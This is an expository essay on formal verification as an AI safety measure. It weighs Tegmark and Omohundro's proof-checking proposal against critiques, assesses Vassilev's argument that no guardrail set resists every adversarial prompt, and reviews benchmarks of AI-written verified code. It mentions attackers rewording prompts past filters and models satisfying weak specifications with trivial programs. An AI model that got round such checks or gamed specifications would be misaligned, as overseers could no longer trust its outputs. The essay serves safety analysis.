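The claim that a missing proof means a flaw needs more care. Tegmark and Omohundro base it on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in everything those axioms describe. The argument is simpler for a computer with finite memory, because one could in principle check every state it can reach. If any state violates the safety property, there is a flaw, and if none does, the record of the check is a proof.

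So if no proof exists, the software has a flaw. But the company only knows that nobody has found a proof. A program with 300 bits of memory already has too many states to check one by one, and there may be a proof shorter than that check that nobody has thought of. The theorem therefore doesn't show that unproved software is unsafe, but the owner can't tell whether it is, which may be a problem in itself.

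Cryptography is a difficult case for the argument that proofs could hold against attackers more capable than people. Nobody can prove that a stranger will never log in without being given the key, because the stranger might guess it. Most cryptography also rests on unproved mathematical assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro want their protected hardware to check cryptographic signatures, so its guarantees would depend on those assumptions. Such an attacker might overturn one, as Mythos Preview partly did with HAWK.

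### Why finding proofs might become cheap

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. If each symbol has two possible values, there are $2^{200}$ candidate proofs of length 200. But if someone can split the problem into two parts with proofs of length 100 each, the number of candidates falls to

$$2^{100} + 2^{100} = 2^{101}.$$

Most of the skill is in choosing the parts, as when people break a hard problem into easier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to become good at this. Checking the result takes no such skill, and they mention a checker for the proof language Metamath that has only 300 lines of Python.

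Because of this difference between finding and checking, people can use proofs from an AI system they don't trust. Under the proposal, AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker. The flaws in Lean's checker show why that restriction matters, and that checkers written by people can also contain mistakes.

### From software to machines

Software that comes with its own proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula in the late 1990s. At Mara's company it might work like this:

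1. The company writes down precisely what the file server must and must not do.
2. An AI system writes a new server, together with a proof that it meets this specification.
3. A small checker verifies the proof.
4. The computer runs the new server only if the proof is valid.

Nobody at the company has to understand the proof. They only have to understand the specification and trust the checker and the computer.

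Tegmark and Omohundro extend the scheme to physical devices. Without a proof, a processor would not run a program, a drone would not fly, and a DNA synthesiser would not make a sequence. They propose starting with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then moving on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make those chips.

For this to work, an attacker mustn't be able to open the device and bypass the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's cryptographic keys. Their list of open challenges includes proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack. They also concede that an attacker who uses enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that someone could disable a device by deliberately setting off the erasure.

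### Where the critics agree

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) accepts that formal verification is useful for software. Its main example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the software would not fail because of bugs in its code. The guarantee didn't cover whether the landing would succeed, or even whether a faulty transistor in the computer would make the software fail.

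Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

The comparison with Mars is less discouraging for computer security than it looks. Most of what can go wrong on the way to Mars is physical, but a stranger on the internet can reach Mara's server only by sending it messages. If the server handles every message correctly, that attacker loses most of their options. Verified software may make little difference against a burglar or a dishonest employee, who can attack in other ways.

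Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is also broadly in favour of using AI to produce verified software. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs against properties their developers state, so he is not opposed to precise specifications. But he argues that people have claimed too much for proofs about AI systems and the world they act in.

One of his objections is that large neural networks are far too big for existing tools to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, and expect that the programs carrying proofs will not be neural networks. Omohundro later proposed a gatekeeper, which leaves the network unverified but checks a proof before any of the network's actions take effect. This is similar to Anderson's reference monitor, except that a request needs a valid proof instead of a permission.

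### Where they disagree

The DNA synthesiser is the clearest example of the disagreement. Dickson argues that proving a new sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

A simulation also requires data on the body's starting state. Dickson describes a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would still contain errors.

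Hatfield-Dodds makes a more general objection. A proof about the world needs a safety specification and a world model, which is a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. Somebody then has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He thinks this only moves the original problem into the world model, and would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

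Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which DNA is safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would have to prove only that it makes nothing else. The stronger version that the critics attack does have a basis in the 2023 paper, which refers to designs that are "provably safe for humans", but the narrower proposal is much more realistic.

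It is also a permission system. The list works like the table on Mara's server, and a proof could show that the machine always follows it. Biologists would still have to judge whether the sequences on the list are harmless. A scientist who needs a new sequence has to wait for the board, and such delays are usual in systems that refuse whatever a rule doesn't permit.

Dickson has another objection that this reply doesn't address. Even if a proof about a machine's design is valid, a buyer has to know that the physical machine matches the design and contains no hidden circuit. Dickson expects this to require intensive and continuous physical inspection. A buyer of software can check the exact file that will run, but still has to know that the processor running it matches its design.

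Omohundro's general answer to sceptics is that they have the argument backwards, because the lack of a proof is itself a warning, though he doesn't think proofs make safety easy. He also points out that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever they have already built.

This argument is persuasive for software, where seL4 shows that people can design a system to be provable and then prove it. It is less persuasive for the physical world, because needing a proof doesn't mean we will get one. If safety against a very capable attacker requires a proof, and Dickson is right that no such proof will be available soon, many physical systems will be unsafe.

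Quantitative safety bounds may offer a middle position. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggested banning AI systems of human-level generality unless they have at least such bounds, much as the law requires for drugs. Drug regulators rely on measured risks, not certainty. Dickson thinks such estimates are much more reasonable to hope for than a guarantee, but much less interesting. An estimate that a machine makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time would not reassure many people.

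### Does Gödel's incompleteness theorem doom every set of rules?

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, claims to have proved that no finite set of guardrails on an AI system is robust against every adversarial prompt. NIST presents the proof in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model ...* (2026). Guardrails are the filters and other controls meant to stop the system from producing forbidden content or taking forbidden actions. This result is close to the strongest version of the claim about rules.

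Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The proof concerns statements of the form "no program of $n$ bits or fewer outputs the prompt $x$". Take $n$ to be a million:

1. There are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
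2. Suppose that a checker could confirm a proof of the statement for one of these prompts. We could then write a program that tries every blocked prompt and every possible proof until the checker confirms one, and outputs that prompt.
3. The only part of this program that depends on $n$ is the number itself, which takes about 20 bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020.
4. So a program of 10,020 bits outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of up to a million bits can output. This is a contradiction, and the checker can therefore never confirm such a statement.

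This is a sound and well-known result about what a reliable checker can prove. But Vassilev's further conclusion, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, doesn't follow from it. The statement the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without confirming it. The prompts in the proof all come from the set that the policy already blocks.

A filter that blocks every message is a simple counterexample. It meets all the conditions of the theorem, and there are true statements about program length that it can't confirm, yet no message gets through. That filter is useless, but a payroll assistant that accepts only ten fixed questions would also meet the conditions.

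Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, whose prompts have limited length. That proof has an additional gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, so a checker that fails to confirm it is working properly.

The conclusion may well be true of chatbots anyway because, as Vassilev also argues less formally, human language is ambiguous. A request such as "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief. If the policy depends on intention, no finite list of forbidden phrases will capture it. Automated attackers got past learned filters by rewording their attacks, which supports this better than the theorem does.

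The argument doesn't carry over to role-based access control and policy engines, though Vassilev counts them among the guardrails. Once all 100,000 possible requests to Mara's server have been compared with what the company wants, there can be no unknown way to evade that check, and Cedar's solver can cover an unlimited number of requests. NIST itself treats traditional deterministic software separately, noting that finding and exploiting unknown flaws in it has often taken the resources of a state. An AI agent that reads email may always be open to some misleading message, but if it lacks permission to open the salary file, no message can grant that permission.

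Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, also argues that specifying correct behaviour through rules has fundamental limits. In work still in progress, Young finds that even simplified forms of checking one's own meaning are NP-complete. Problems in this class probably have no method of solution that is fast in every case, but a proposed solution is always easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro want to exploit this same difference between finding a solution and checking it.

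### What a proof costs

If a specialist costs $150,000 a year, the 11 to 20 person-years spent on seL4's proof come to roughly $200 to $350 per line of code.

Few companies would pay that much for a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that for most systems the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of proving them absent, partly because users, rather than developers, bear much of the damage. Suppose Mara's server has 5,000 lines and a proof costs $250 a line, or $1.25 million in total. If a breach would cost $5 million and has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is $500,000, so the company does without the proof.

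Capable AI systems could change both the expected loss from a breach and the price of a proof. The proof becomes worth buying if automated attackers raise the chance of a breach to 50%, which brings the expected loss to $2.5 million. It is also worth buying at the old risk if automated provers lower the price to $25 a line.

### How well AI systems write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) whether language models can write a program and its proof from a formal specification. The models had up to five attempts on most tasks and received the proof checker's error messages after each failure.

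| Language | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

Most of the tasks required a single function, and a typical solution had fewer than 100 lines, so these programs were much smaller and simpler than a file server. In one task, the model had to write code that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, and prove that the result represents their sum.

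Part of the gap between Dafny and Rust matters for security. Dafny's integers can be arbitrarily large, while Rust programs have to handle fixed-size integers that can overflow. The original bounds check on Mara's server would have been correct with Dafny's integers, but it failed to account for overflow on the machine. On a set of 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny and 5% in Rust.

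These figures are out of date because they come from mid-2025 models. On an older test, which only requires adding the proof to an existing Dafny program, the best result had risen from 68% to 89% in just over a year. (The paper's summary gives 96%, but that combines the successes of several models.) Since then, ten AI agents have written and verified lean-zip. Researchers have also moved on to harder tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, which requires a model to complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository.

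*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system at GitHub that automates even more of the work. AI agents study an existing codebase, decide what to specify, write the specifications and prove theorems about them in Lean, with almost no human labour. On three real codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because a theorem that sorting an empty list gives an empty list counts as much towards the total as a theorem that no outsider can take control of the drone. The figures are also the developer's own. Still, a few years ago anyone who wanted a thousand theorems about their code would have had to pay specialists to prove them, and Kleppmann's expectation that the process will become fully automatic within a few years no longer seems far-fetched.

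### Knowing which property to ask for

Proofs that take little effort to produce would help Mara's company only if it chose the right properties to prove. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. The models' solutions met these specifications, sometimes with a trivial program because the specification required nothing more.

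An attacker could exploit such a gap without invalidating any proof. Balancer's users needed a guarantee that no trade could reduce the value of a share. Nobody asked a modern AI system to check that property, though one might have quickly proved or disproved it.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make sure it is complete. AI systems can propose properties, as Lean Squad does, and search for behaviour that satisfies a specification but looks harmful. This is the same kind of search that finds flaws in code, but it should be easier because a good specification is usually much shorter than the program. A search that finds nothing still doesn't prove that the specification is complete.

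Someone also has to judge whether the behaviour it finds is harmful, and that depends on what the company wants. Participants in a 2026 workshop concluded that computer scientists need to rethink how they capture users' intentions now that AI writes so much of the code (Computing Research Association, *Beyond Code*, 2026).

Even a property that seems obvious can leave out something important. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention, as an example of poor security, that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that the missiles required a valid code would have been correct throughout that time, even though the code was easy to guess.
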